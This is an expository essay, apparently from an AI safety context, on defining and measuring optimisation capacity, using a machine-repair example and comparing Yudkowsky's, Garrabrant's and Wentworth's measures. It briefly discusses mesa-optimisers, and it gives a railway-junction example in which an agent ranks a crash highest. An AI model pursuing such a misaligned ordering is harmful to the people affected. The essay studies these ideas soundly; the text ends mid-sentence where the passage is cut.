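# Measuring the optimisation capacity of a system and its components

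## Optimisation, its six components and the units of measurement

In the study of agents and AI safety, optimisation means steering some part of the world towards outcomes that rank high on an ordering. The ordering might put a warm room above a cold one, or a won chess game above a lost one. This sense is broader than the mathematical one, finding the largest or smallest value of a function, and includes what thermostats, plants and people do as well as computer programs. A system's optimisation capacity is how far it can move outcomes up a given ordering, compared with what would happen without it. Interest in measuring this capacity comes largely from AI safety, where the worry is that people are building very strong optimisers while understanding optimisation poorly.

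A small example shows what a measurement needs. A machine has broken down with one of eight equally likely faults, each with its own repair. A repairer tries one repair, after which the machine either runs or stays broken. The default distribution is the set of probabilities of the outcomes when the system, here the repairer, is absent or acts at random. A random pick succeeds 1 time in 8, so the default distribution is 1/8 for running and 7/8 for broken. Absence would give a different distribution, because a machine that nobody touches never runs again. Measured against that baseline, even a lucky guess would appear to show extraordinary skill, so the random pick is the more informative baseline.

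### Three meanings of the word

*Optimization*, a glossary entry by Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the theory of what agents are), describes optimisation as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states. Dovetail adds that people in the field define the word differently, both formally and intuitively.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger called optimisation notoriously difficult to define and pointed to a recent attempt by Alex Flint. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a wide set of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, and that keeps doing so when disturbed. Examples include a ball in a valley and a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, taking repeated small steps that reduce an error function. If someone changes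 the program's current estimate to 3 while it is running, the later steps still bring it to about 1.414. A satellite is not an optimising system, because a push leaves it in a new orbit with no tendency to return. Flint considers the whole system at once, such as the ball together with the valley, and does not require any one part to do the optimising. A tree, for example, keeps growing towards its full height after someone cuts off a branch, although no separate organ steers its growth.

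Alex Altair's *Draft*, an unfinished introduction to the subject, replaces the target set with an ordering of the states. Optimisation happens when the state moves up that ordering over time, and the ordering need not be anyone's preference. Altair measures the position reached by adding up the probability of all states that rank at least as high, then counting the halvings needed to get from 1 to that probability. If eight equally likely states are ranked from worst to best, the probability for the best is 1/8, which is three halvings, or 3 bits. The worst scores 0. For someone who flips three coins and wants heads, three heads also score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1, because half of all results are at least that good.

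Because any ordering is allowed, one can declare whatever path a system happened to follow to be the ordering, and so find strong optimisation in anything. Altair grants this in reply to a reader and treats it as a separate problem with its own solution. Altair and Flint also differ over luck. If a repairer guesses blindly and happens to be right, Altair counts this as a 3-bit outcome, whereas Flint counts a success only if the repairer would also have succeeded with the other faults.

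*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. The paper's counterexample is a bottle cap, which keeps water in but runs no search itself; its designer did the searching. The paper treats ordinary image classifiers the same way, because training optimises them but they do not in general optimise anything themselves. A trained model that did run such a search would be a learned optimiser, also known as a mesa-optimiser. Finding out whether real networks contain one requires examining their internals.

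Flint's and Altair's definitions describe behaviour, so one can apply them by watching how the state changes, without examining the system's internals. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, and they state explicitly that input-output behaviour does not determine whether a system is one.

Search and optimisation by a behavioural standard can each occur without the other. Suppose a box has eight fault sensors, each wired to the matching repair tool. It fixes every machine, so it optimises by either behavioural standard, although no part of it searches or ranks options. Now suppose a technician carefully compares all eight repairs using a manual whose fault codes are wrong. The technician has searched, but the machine stays broken.

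In *Selection vs Control*, a response to the work on learned optimisation, Abram Demski makes a related distinction. A selection process, such as a program that tries thousands of designs and keeps the best, can test each option before committing to one. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world. Selection describes how a process works internally, whereas control concerns only how well it does its job. Demski objects that a definition limited to selection excludes plants, which achieve complicated goals with no target apparently represented anywhere. Chess programs belong in both groups because they search for each move and every move counts in the real game. One reader's reply generalises the case of the faulty manual, arguing that a search always runs within the system's own model of the world, so if the model is wrong, the search may improve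 nothing outside it.

Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how closely search and behaviour are linked. They assume that search is enough structure to produce coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Optimisation capacity is a behavioural measure, closest to Altair's ordering, so a high score does not show what kind of mechanism produced it.

### What goes into a repair

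A working list of what has to go right between the fault and the running machine has six components, each of which can fail on its own.

The *state* is the part of the world to be steered, with its own dynamics and uncertainty. In this example, it is which of the eight faults the machine has. *Observation* is the information about the state that reaches the repairer, such as a warning light that comes on for faults 1 to 4 and stays dark for faults 5 to 8. *Encoding* is what she keeps of her observations, and in what form. She keeps all the information if she writes "light on" on the job card, but none if the card only has a box for "inspected". *Evaluation* is how she scores candidates. With the light on, repairs 1 to 4 each have a 1 in 4 chance of working and the others have none. *Planning* is how she generates and compares candidates to reach a choice. *Actuation* is the effect of the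 chosen repair on the machine, which may fall short of what she intended if a bolt shears.

With a working light, a full job card and sound judgement, the repairer succeeds 1 time in 4. With a blank card, she succeeds only 1 time in 8. A bad planning habit has the same effect. If she only ever thinks of repairs 5 to 8, she always fails when the light is on and succeeds 1 time in 4 when it is off, which averages 1 in 8. Both faults reduce her success rate to that of blind guessing, but they are in different components.

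The natural way to find out whether a part matters is to change only that part. Dovetail's glossary proposes this test under *Optimizer*: if two states of a system differ in only one region, and only one of them leads to optimisation, that is good evidence for crediting that region with the optimisation. The entry also notes that the test can fail, because changing parts one at a time may have quite different effects from changing several together. With two identical warning lights, for example, breaking either one alone doesn't change the repairer's success rate, but breaking both cuts it by half.

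### Entropy, information, divergence and capacity

The common unit is the bit. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, credits the word, a contraction of "binary digit", to J. W. Tukey. One bit corresponds to halving a set of equally likely possibilities. Picking out the right fault from eight equally likely ones takes three halvings, from eight to four to two to one, so it takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits.

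Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

For the eight equally likely faults, the entropy is 3 bits. If the workshop's records show that fault 1 causes half of all breakdowns and the other seven share the rest equally, the entropy falls to about 2.40 bits, because the repairer is less uncertain about the fault before she inspects anything.

Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another: $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$, where $H(X\mid Y)$ is the entropy of $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. The warning light leaves four equally likely faults whichever way it reads, so it reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2 and provides 1 bit of information about the fault. If the light gives the wrong reading 1 time in 10, the mutual information falls by almost half, to 0.53 bits. But if the repairer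 still trusts the light, her success rate falls by only a tenth, from 25% to 22.5%.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Let $Q$ be the default distribution, with 1/8 on running and 7/8 on broken. A repairer who always succeeds has a divergence of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits from it. One who succeeds half the time has

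$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/8} + \tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{7/8} \approx 0.60 \text{ bits}.$$

Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.46 instead, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Anyone who reports a KL divergence therefore has to say which distribution came first.

Channel capacity is the most information that a noisy link can carry per use, however the inputs are chosen. Suppose the repairer works from a panel of eight buttons arranged in a circle, each of which reliably sets off a different repair. The panel's capacity is 3 bits per press, just as Shannon gives a teletype with 32 symbols a capacity of 5 bits per symbol. If the panel wears out so that each button is equally likely to set off its own repair or that of the next button round the circle, the noise removes 1 bit per press and the capacity falls to 2 bits. The repairer can achieve this capacity by using only every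 other button, because no two of those four can set off the same repair.

Capacity depends only on the link, whereas mutual information also depends on how often each input occurs. In a workshop where only faults 1 to 4 occur, a perfect warning light is always on, so its mutual information with the fault is zero, but its capacity is still 1 bit.

Four of the quantities are measured in bits, so they are easy to confuse. The repairer who succeeds half the time raises the chance of a running machine from 1/8 to 1/2. That is two doublings, so someone might fairly report 2 bits. The KL divergence for the same repairer is 0.60 bits, because it averages over her failures as well. Bits also do not measure usefulness. Shannon treated the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and a gauge that shows the machine's age to the day may provide many bits, none of them about the fault.

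### Other ways to divide an optimiser

Several published models resemble the six-part list, and the perception–action loop is the closest in spirit. *Organization of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop of Evolved Agents* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2004) models an agent with four random variables at each time step: its sensor input, its action, its memory and the rest of the environment. The environment affects the sensor input, the input and memory together determine the action and the next memory, and the action then affects the environment. Mutual information measures the flow of information between any two of these variables. The model doesn't represent evaluation and planning separately, but includes both in the mapping from input and memory to action. It therefore applies equally well to the hard-wired repair box and to a chess program.

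Another division separates an agent into goals, implementation capacity (the ability to act), situational awareness and planning capacity. It comes from asking whether separate systems could supply these parts. For example, a patient may supply the goal and carry out the treatment, while a doctor supplies the diagnosis and the treatment plan. Situational awareness combines observation and encoding, and adds general knowledge of the world. Goals cover only part of evaluation, because a repairer whose only goal is a running machine can still rank the possible repairs badly.

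A finer division splits the choice itself into proposing candidates, promoting or demoting them, and acting on the result. A system that only ever proposes one candidate merely reacts. "Planning" covers both generating candidates and comparing them, but it is useful to measure the two separately. A repairer who only ever thinks of two of the eight repairs can succeed at most 1 time in 4, even if she knows exactly which fault she is facing, and better scoring would not raise that limit.

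*A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) describes an optimiser that runs on large language models by its search space and its algorithm, with an evaluation function that returns a score. *OptiCom* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown for programs in which a language model repeatedly revises a candidate solution, such as a piece of code. It distinguishes six functions: the artifact under revision, the query that gathers evidence about it, the operator that produces new versions, evaluation, memory, and a strategy that coordinates the rest and allocates resources. It does not list actuation separately because, in these programs, writing the new version is itself the action, and there is no physical step that could fail.

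| Component | Goals, capacities and awareness | Propose, promote, act | Klyubin and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | outside the agent | outside the scheme | rest of the environment | artifact |
| Observation | situational awareness | outside the scheme | sensor input | query |
| Encoding | situational awareness | the input to proposing | memory | memory |
| Evaluation | goals, in part | promote | no separate term | evaluation |
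| Planning | planning capacity | propose, promote | no separate term | operator, strategy |
| Actuation | implementation capacity | act | action | no separate term |

The matches are loose. Wei and colleagues insist that their six items are functions, which may share code or be absent. The same caution applies to the six components of a repair, so evaluation and planning may not occupy different places in a brain or a neural network.

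Two experiments suggest that measuring the parts one at a time will cause problems. Klyubin and colleagues evolved simple controllers for an agent on a grid. The agent's only sensor showed which neighbouring cell had the strongest signal from a central source. The controllers had to end with as much information as possible in memory about where the agent had started. Controllers that could move the agent freely clearly outperformed those that had to follow the signal. Movement affected what the sensor detected, so scoring the sensor under a fixed movement rule will miss some of the information the agent can gather.

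Wei and colleagues tested an optimiser on the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks for an arrangement of points whose smallest triangle is as large as possible. They started from candidates that had failed a task-specific check and counted how often the optimiser recovered. The reference set-up recovered in 46.7% of trials. Switching the query to active probing raised this to 76.7%, as did switching the operator to targeted repair. Both changes together raised it to 83.3%. Each rate is based on only 30 trials, and Wei and colleagues do not claim a general interaction effect. Still, each change added 30 points on its own but less than 7 once the other was in place, which a separate score for each component would not have shown.

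## Measuring the system as a whole

A score for a whole system depends on four choices: which outcomes to tell apart, how to rank them, which default distribution $Q$ to compare with, and which formula to use. The measurer then runs or models the system to find the achieved distribution $P$, the probabilities of the outcomes when the system acts. In the main example, a repairer succeeds half the time, so the probability of a running machine is 1/2 under $P$, compared with 1/8 under $Q$, which represents random repair.

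The ranking can be an ordering alone or a utility function $u$, which gives each outcome a number and so can also rank gambles. Suppose a machine can run well, run slowly or stay broken. The ordering alone does not determine whether a certainty of running slowly is better than an even chance of running well or staying broken. If the utilities are 4, 3 and 0 respectively, the certainty is better, because its utility is 3 and the gamble's expected utility is 2. The same problem arises when scoring a system over time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that with only an ordering, one can pick a quantile of the ranks a system passes through, such as the worst or the median, but cannot average them. Altair's conversion of ranks into bits makes averaging possible, but it requires a probability distribution.

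### Yudkowsky's measure

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed the score that Altair's count of halvings follows, the negative logarithm of the default probability of doing at least as well:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y\,\succeq\,x} Q(y).$$

A running machine scores $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$ bits. A broken one scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good as a broken machine. In the simplest case, Yudkowsky counts outcomes, which treats them all as equally likely. Weighting them by their probability under the default is safer. Otherwise, adding a million ways for the laws of physics to fail, all ranked at the bottom, would give an ordinary outcome a high score.

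A system's score is the average score of its outcomes, weighted by how often it achieves each one. The repairer who succeeds half the time gets $\tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 1.5$ bits. Random repair gets $\tfrac18 \cdot 3 = 0.375$ bits even though it is the default, because no outcome scores below zero, so bad outcomes can't offset good ones. With eight equally likely outcomes ranked from worst to best, a system that changes nothing averages 1.09 bits, and this average approaches $1/\ln 2 \approx 1.44$ as the ranking gets finer. Small scores therefore mean little until the default's score is subtracted, which leaves 1.125 bits for the repairer.

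The ordering matters as much as the default. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railway junction with two switches and so four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. The agent in control agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. If all four settings are equally likely by default, an agent that causes the crash scores 2 bits on its own ordering and 0 on the human one.

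Yudkowsky interprets the score as a measure of how improbable the result would be without an optimiser. On this reading, a high score is strong evidence that there was one. A commenter pointed out that the strength of the evidence also depends on how probable the same result would be with an optimiser present. Suppose that any optimiser in some field would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits or more would occur by chance only 1 time in 1,024, but a 10-bit result would still be evidence *against* an optimiser, because an optimiser would have done far better.

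### Wentworth's link to description length

Yudkowsky's score uses only ranks, so it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects utility to bits through codes. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable outcomes and long ones to improbable outcomes: an outcome with probability $M(x)$ gets $-\log_2 M(x)$ bits. Any utility function over finitely many outcomes yields such a distribution:

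$$M(x) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{u(y)}}.$$

If outcomes actually follow $P$, the average description has length

$$-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 M(x) = \log_2 \sum_y 2^{u(y)} - \mathbb{E}_P[u],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_P[u]$ is the expected utility under $P$. The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the system does, so each extra unit of expected utility shortens the average description by one bit. To maximise expected utility is to make the world cheap to describe in a code designed for a world where good outcomes are common.

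If a running machine has utility 3 and a broken one has utility 0, then $M$ assigns probability 8/9 to running, and describing the running and broken states takes 0.17 and 3.17 bits respectively. The average is 2.79 bits under random repair and 1.67 bits for the repairer who succeeds half the time, a saving of 1.125 bits. If a running machine has utility 6 instead, the saving doubles to 2.25 bits, although the repairer has done nothing differently. The saving in bits is equal to the gain in expected utility, so it depends on the scale chosen for utility, which has no natural unit.

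Wentworth was more interested in giving utility functions a meaning than in scoring anyone. The average description length is the sum $H(P) + D(P\,\|\,M)$. The entropy $H(P)$ measures how unpredictable the results are, and the KL divergence $D(P\,\|\,M)$ measures how far they are from the distribution that the goal describes. For the half-successful repairer, these are 1 bit and 0.67 bits. When the entropy is fixed, optimising means making the world resemble a particular model.

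### Garrabrant's least-disturbance measure

Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, present a proposal by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations. It begins with disturbance, meaning how far an action shifts the probabilities, whether for better or worse. The score is the least disturbance that would have achieved an equally good expected result:

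$$\mathrm{OP}_G = \min_{R:\ \mathbb{E}_R[u]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_P[u]} D(R\,\|\,Q).$$

Here $R$ ranges over all distributions of outcomes. When there are only two outcomes, no distribution closer to the default than $P$ does as well as $P$, so the score is $D(P\,\|\,Q)$. This gives 0.60 bits for the half-successful repairer, 0 for random repair and 3 for a repairer who never fails. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel write the divergence as $D(Q\,\|\,R)$, with the default first. Under the usual definition of KL divergence, that order gives 0.46 bits for half success and infinity for perfect success, so the formula above puts the default second.

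When results are worse than the default, the score is minus the smallest $D(P\,\|\,R)$ over all $R$ at least as good as $Q$. A repairer who fails every time scores −0.19 bits, compared with 0 under Yudkowsky's measure.

With three outcomes, the minimum can be smaller than the actual distance from the default. Suppose the machine is equally likely by default to run well, run slowly or stay broken, with utilities 4, 3 and 0, and a repairer always leaves it running slowly. Her results lie $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits from the default. A distribution of 48% well, 36% slow and 16% broken has the same expected utility, 3, but lies only 0.12 bits away. Her score is therefore 0.12 bits, because the rest of the change was not needed to reach that expected utility.

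The distribution that reaches a given expected utility with the least divergence from the default always has the same form. To get it, we multiply each default probability by $e^{k u(x)}$ and rescale so that the total is 1. Cross and colleagues call a system that acts this way a Boltzmann optimiser and call $k$ its optimising power. At $k=0$ the distribution is the default, and as $k$ grows, the probability gathers on the best outcomes. With utilities of 1 and 0, a repairer that succeeds half the time has $k = \ln 7 \approx 1.95$, and a perfect one has infinite $k$. However, $k$ is a poor score because it changes with the units of utility. The definition also admits optimisers that jump straight to the best outcome for any $k$ above zero, so two systems with the same $k$ can produce different results.

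### Why one repairer gets 1.5 bits and 0.60 bits

Writing out the divergence shows where the gap between the two scores comes from:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12\log_2 8 + \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac87 - H(P) \approx 1.5 + 0.10 - 1.$$

The 1.5 is Yudkowsky's average. The 0.10 arises because failure is not quite certain by default. The 1 bit is the entropy of the repairer's results, since the next machine is equally likely to run or not. Yudkowsky's average counts each success in full and does not subtract this entropy.

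The two measures converge as batches get larger. Suppose the workshop treats a whole batch as one outcome and ranks batches by how many machines run. Random repair gets at least 5 machines out of 10 running with probability 0.0045, so a batch with exactly 5 running scores 7.8 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, or 0.78 per machine. For 50 out of 100 the score is 63.1 bits, or 0.63 per machine, and with larger batches the score per machine approaches Garrabrant's figure of 0.60. That figure is therefore the surprise per machine in a long record. Averaging machine by machine would give the batch of 100 a total of 150 bits, far more than the 63.1 bits it scores as a whole.

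### What a good measure should satisfy

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that would do for utility what Shannon's did for probability. Write $S(P)$ for the score of $P$, given a default and a utility function. They list seven desiderata:

1. Continuity: small changes in $P$, $Q$ or $u$ produce only small changes in the score.
2. Scale invariance: multiplying $u$ by a positive constant changes nothing.
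3. Translation invariance: adding a constant to $u$ changes nothing.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: if $\mathbb{E}_P[u] = \mathbb{E}_Q[u]$, the score is 0.
5. Strict monotonicity: higher expected utility means a higher score.
6. Convex-linearity: $S(\lambda P_1 + (1-\lambda)P_2) = \lambda S(P_1) + (1-\lambda)S(P_2)$ for any $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.
7. The measure is interesting and not weird.

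The list includes the two invariances because a utility function represents the same preferences after a change of unit or zero point. Convex-linearity makes the score of a distribution the average of the scores of single outcomes, just as entropy averages the information in single messages. The last item is informal. A measure should offer some insight that expected utility doesn't, and outcomes that never happen shouldn't change it.

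The first six turn out to leave only expected utility in different units. Convex-linearity means that $S(P) = \sum_x P(x) f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the score for getting $x$ with certainty. By monotonicity, $f$ has to rank every gamble as $u$ does. Take the slow machine again. Its utility of 3 equals that of a gamble with a 3/4 chance of running well and a 1/4 chance of staying broken. Then $f$ must rate the two equally as well. If it didn't, a slight change in the odds would make the gamble better by one standard and worse by the other. So

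$$f(\text{slow}) = \tfrac34 f(\text{well}) + \tfrac14 f(\text{broken}),$$

and every other outcome likewise keeps its relative position between best and worst. This means that $f = a u + b$ for some positive $a$. Because the default has to score zero, $b$ must equal $-a\,\mathbb{E}_Q[u]$, which leaves

$$S(P) = a\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P[u] - \mathbb{E}_Q[u]\big).$$

The invariances add only that $a$ must shrink in proportion when someone stretches the scale of $u$. Dividing by the utility difference between two chosen outcomes achieves this. (The argument leaves aside utility functions that rate everything the same, because scaling and continuity would then force all scores to zero.)

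For the repairer, dividing by the difference in utility between running and broken gives 3/8. This means her success rate is 37.5 percentage points above chance, which we could calculate without a new theory. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the result moderately strong evidence, but not proof, that nothing interesting satisfies the first six, because $a$ could depend on $Q$ and $u$ in some subtler way. One option is to divide by the standard deviation of utility under the default, which gives the repairer 1.13. This is more useful for comparing tasks, but it is still a rescaled expected utility, much like the effect sizes that statisticians report.

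Each measure therefore involves a trade-off. In the table, a running machine is worth 3 in Wentworth's code and 1 in the last two rows, and a broken machine is worth 0 throughout.

| Measure | Random repair | Half success | Always succeeds | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, averaged | 0.375 | 1.5 | 3 | continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Garrabrant | 0 | 0.60 | 3 | convex-linearity |
| Bits saved in Wentworth's code | 0 | 1.125 | 2.625 | scale invariance |
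| Gain divided by default utility | 0 | 3 | 7 | translation invariance |
| Gain divided by best minus worst | 0 | 0.375 | 0.875 | being interesting |

Yudkowsky's measure can violate monotonicity only when there are at least three outcomes. If all three are equally likely by default, a repairer who always leaves the machine running slowly scores 0.58 bits. A repairer who gets it running well half the time and leaves it broken otherwise scores 0.79, despite the lower expected utility. Garrabrant's measure reverses the order, with 0.12 for the first repairer and −0.02 for the second. Yudkowsky's measure also violates continuity when two outcomes become equal in utility. If the slow machine's utility rises to 4, matching that of a machine that runs well, the score for a machine that runs well drops abruptly from 1.58 bits to 0.58. Garrabrant's measure has no such jumps as long as every outcome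 has some default probability and the result falls short of certain success.

Dividing the gain by the default utility follows an early suggestion of Altair's. Adding 10 to both utilities lowers the half-successful repairer's score from 3 to 0.04. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also tried a version of Yudkowsky's measure that weights each outcome by how far its utility exceeds the worst. This version gives a running machine 0 bits when there are only two outcomes, but 2.17 bits when the outcomes also include an explosion with utility −1 that never happens. The seventh item was written to address this kind of behaviour.

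One reader objected to the list by comparing taking a menial job with robbing someone and getting away with it. If the job pays better, monotonicity gives it the higher score, even though the robbery is surely harder to pull off. MacDermott replied that one may want to credit only useful optimisation, because a difficult crime that earns little is not an impressive way to make money. A formula can't settle this disagreement, which is about whether the score should measure difficulty or benefit.

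### Choosing the default distribution

If the baseline is the repairer's absence, any successful repair scores infinitely many bits, because its default probability is zero. A perfect repairer scores 3 bits compared with random repair, and 2 bits compared with a novice who can read the warning light and succeeds 1 time in 4. Yudkowsky observes that people make this last kind of comparison without noticing. They treat solutions that seem obvious to them as probable and so give them little credit, which is one reason he gives for the complaint that AI has made no progress. The score also depends on which occasion is being measured. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue made a single effort of optimisation, but the program had to optimise afresh in every game.

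A deeper objection is that the default is only an observer's expectation. An observer who knows how a repair box is wired isn't surprised when it works. If the score measures surprise, then learning more about the box makes it less of an optimiser, and nothing would be an optimiser to someone who knew everything. Altair replies that the score measures how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were present. The observer can work this out without believing that hypothesis, and studying the wiring doesn't change the answer. He adds that the score measures optimisation without defining it, much as length measures an object without defining what an object is.

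MacDermott's example is a room-tidying robot. Suppose he thinks the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits. The more confident he is that the room would otherwise have stayed messy, the higher the score. Instead of imagining the room without the robot, one can run an experiment by setting up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and comparing the results.

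I find no equally good answer to the question of what exactly to take away.

A passenger whose friend drives her to the airport through a strange city can predict that they will arrive, even though she can't predict the turns. The natural baseline is for the friend to turn at random at each junction. To construct it, the passenger has to remove the friend's competence from her model of the world while keeping the roads and the car, which requires her to know already which part of the system is the agent. The measures therefore work better for scoring an already identified agent than for finding one.

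Outcomes also have to be comparable with and without the system. A complete description of the workshop after a repair would include the repairer, so it could never match a workshop without her. Recording only whether the machine runs avoids the problem.

### Padding the state space

Suppose a program sets a memory cell to zero. If the default treats all values as equally likely, the program scores 8 bits for an 8-bit cell and 64 bits for a 64-bit cell, though the task is equally trivial in both cases. Similarly, a program that has to print the smallest number it can, and prints 0, scores 33 bits if the printer allows ten digits and 66 bits if it allows twenty.

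Ranking the outcomes gives some protection against inflating the score by adding irrelevant cells. If the ranking ignores the added cells, Yudkowsky's sum includes all their possible values and the score stays the same. Garrabrant's measure doesn't change either, because the distribution that minimises it leaves irrelevant cells at their default. Flint's comparison of a large basin of attraction with a small target set doesn't use an ordering, so adding cells that always reset to zero can make any system look stronger.

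The printer example remains a problem, because its ordering does rank all the extra possibilities. The example's weak point is its default, since few programs print random twenty-digit numbers when nobody has given them a goal. One could insist on the simplest state space that fits the case, but people may disagree about which is simplest. A theorem limits how much the choice of programming language can affect Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A similar theorem for optimisation scores would help, but it may well be impossible.

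### Easy acts with high scores

An optimisation score does not reliably reflect how much effort an outcome took. Suppose one button brings about the best possible world and another dispenses a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first scores far more. A commenter on Wentworth's essay gives a more realistic example. Someone who types 100 digits of her choice picks one possibility out of $10^{100}$, which scores 332 bits. Someone who brings her wealth to exactly a trillion dollars, starting from anywhere between zero and that amount, picks one out of about $10^{12}$, which scores only 40 bits.

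Stuart Armstrong objects in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that the score measures how hard a solution is to find by random trials, not how good it is. An AI's solution might be thousands of bits rarer than a human's but barely better. In the discussion, a commenter compared finding a number that gives a required sum with finding values that make a logical formula true. The first task is simple subtraction, while no known method solves the second efficiently in general. If the tasks are set up so that a random guess has the same chance of success in both, a pocket calculator scores as high as a machine that solves one of the hardest problems in computing.

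Changing the baseline helps with the buttons. If the baseline is a random press, the best possible world already has probability 1/2, so choosing it scores 1 bit. The other bits are credited to whoever built the button. Armstrong's complaint can also be answered, because the small improvement is a property of the problem. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to get one of them, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

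The calculator case shows a real limit of the score. Armstrong argues in the same discussion that the score measures a whole system, including its hardware and the time it has, rather than an algorithm in the abstract. An exhaustive search may get the maximum score if it has ten years to run, but zero if it has only ten minutes. Two systems with equal scores may therefore differ enormously in what they could do on another task.

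Physical effort raises a similar difficulty. With 10 identical heavy rocks and a wall of 10 rows of 10 cubby-holes, filling the top row and filling the bottom row each pick one arrangement out of about 17 trillion, or 44 bits, but filling the top row takes more lifting. Wentworth replies that energy matters because people could use it for something else, so the outcomes should include those other uses. The commenter wasn't satisfied, since turning one huge stone die to a chosen face might take as much energy as setting a thousand small dice. Setting the thousand dice narrows the possibilities far more, so bits of optimisation don't convert to effort at a fixed rate.

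### Orderings taken from behaviour

All the scores assume that someone fixed the ordering before looking at the results. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested trying every possible goal and keeping the one with the highest score, but noted that this would tend to assign everybody the goal of obeying the laws of physics, which everybody achieves perfectly.

Yudkowsky offers a test based on message length. Attributing a goal to a system is justified only if stating the goal, and how powerfully the system pursues it, shortens the total description of what happens. Suppose a coin lands in a random-looking sequence of 30 heads and tails, and someone suggests that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Stating this goal takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits in describing the flips, so the total description gets no shorter. If the same sequence came up again, the goal would start to shorten the description,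 because it would only have to be stated once.

Even then, a simpler explanation may do better. If a coin always lands heads, that fact is enough to predict its behaviour, without supposing that it wants to land heads. According to Yudkowsky, goals become the better explanation when people can disturb a system enough to lose track of its intermediate steps and still predict where it will end up. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to define a score, which measures how much better a goal predicts choices than random action does. The half-successful repairer's score is also 0.60 bits.

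### Which measure to use

Yudkowsky's score is the natural choice for judging whether anything steered a single striking result. It needs only an ordering and a default. Garrabrant's is better for a system that does the same job many times, because random action scores exactly zero and luck averages out. If the utility already has a meaningful unit, both scores may be unnecessary. For example, if a running machine is worth $800, the half-successful repairer gains $300 per machine over random repair, and an owner can use that figure to decide whether to hire her without taking a logarithm.

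To measure the quality of a decision rather than its result, Yudkowsky suggests scoring a plan by the share of all possible plans with an expected utility at least as high. A repairer who sees only the warning light has 64 possible rules, each assigning one of eight repairs to each of the light's two readings. Sixteen of these rules reach the best available success rate of 1 in 4, so choosing one of them scores 2 bits. Her results score only 0.08 bits on Garrabrant's measure, because the light gives her too little information to do better.

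The default should fit the purpose too. The system's absence is a suitable default for measuring the effect of adding it to the world, while random action is better for measuring how well it uses the options it has. Scores for two systems are comparable only if they use the same outcomes, ordering and default. A low score may also reflect a hard goal more than a weak system. For example, a poet who wants a brilliant sonnet to exist in the Andromeda galaxy will score lower than an equally gifted poet who wants one on her desk.

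Each formula requires probabilities, which have to be calculated or estimated. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody will be able to calculate the score exactly for most real problems. Even in the workshop, if five of ten trials succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 81%, which corresponds to a range of 0.02 to 1.8 bits on Garrabrant's measure. With 500 successes in 1,000 trials, that range narrows to between 0.51 and 0.69 bits.

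## Measuring state and observation

To measure what observation contributes to a system's performance, we have to compare its score with the best score it could get without observing. For example, a repairer who gets half of all machines running may be good at reading their warning lights. But if restarting a machine clears half of all faults, she could do as well without looking at the lights. Her score would be the same in both cases because it depends only on the results.

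A blind policy is a way of acting that uses no information about the current state. It can be a fixed rule, such as always trying repair 1, or a random one, such as rolling a die. A sighted policy lets the action depend on the state. Control engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control. Earplugs are blind, since they muffle every sound in the same way. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound and play an inverted copy of it, but their padding also blocks some sound. The right way to judge the electronics is therefore to compare the headphones with the electronics switched on and off.

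### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

In 2004 Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit on how much a controller can gain by looking. Let $X$ be the state before the action, $A$ the action and $Y$ the state afterwards. The dynamics are the probabilities $P(y\mid x,a)$ of each final state, given the initial state and the action. Touchette and Lloyd measure success by the fall in entropy, $\Delta H = H(X) - H(Y)$, and the information used by $I(X;A)$, which is zero exactly when the policy is blind. The theorem is

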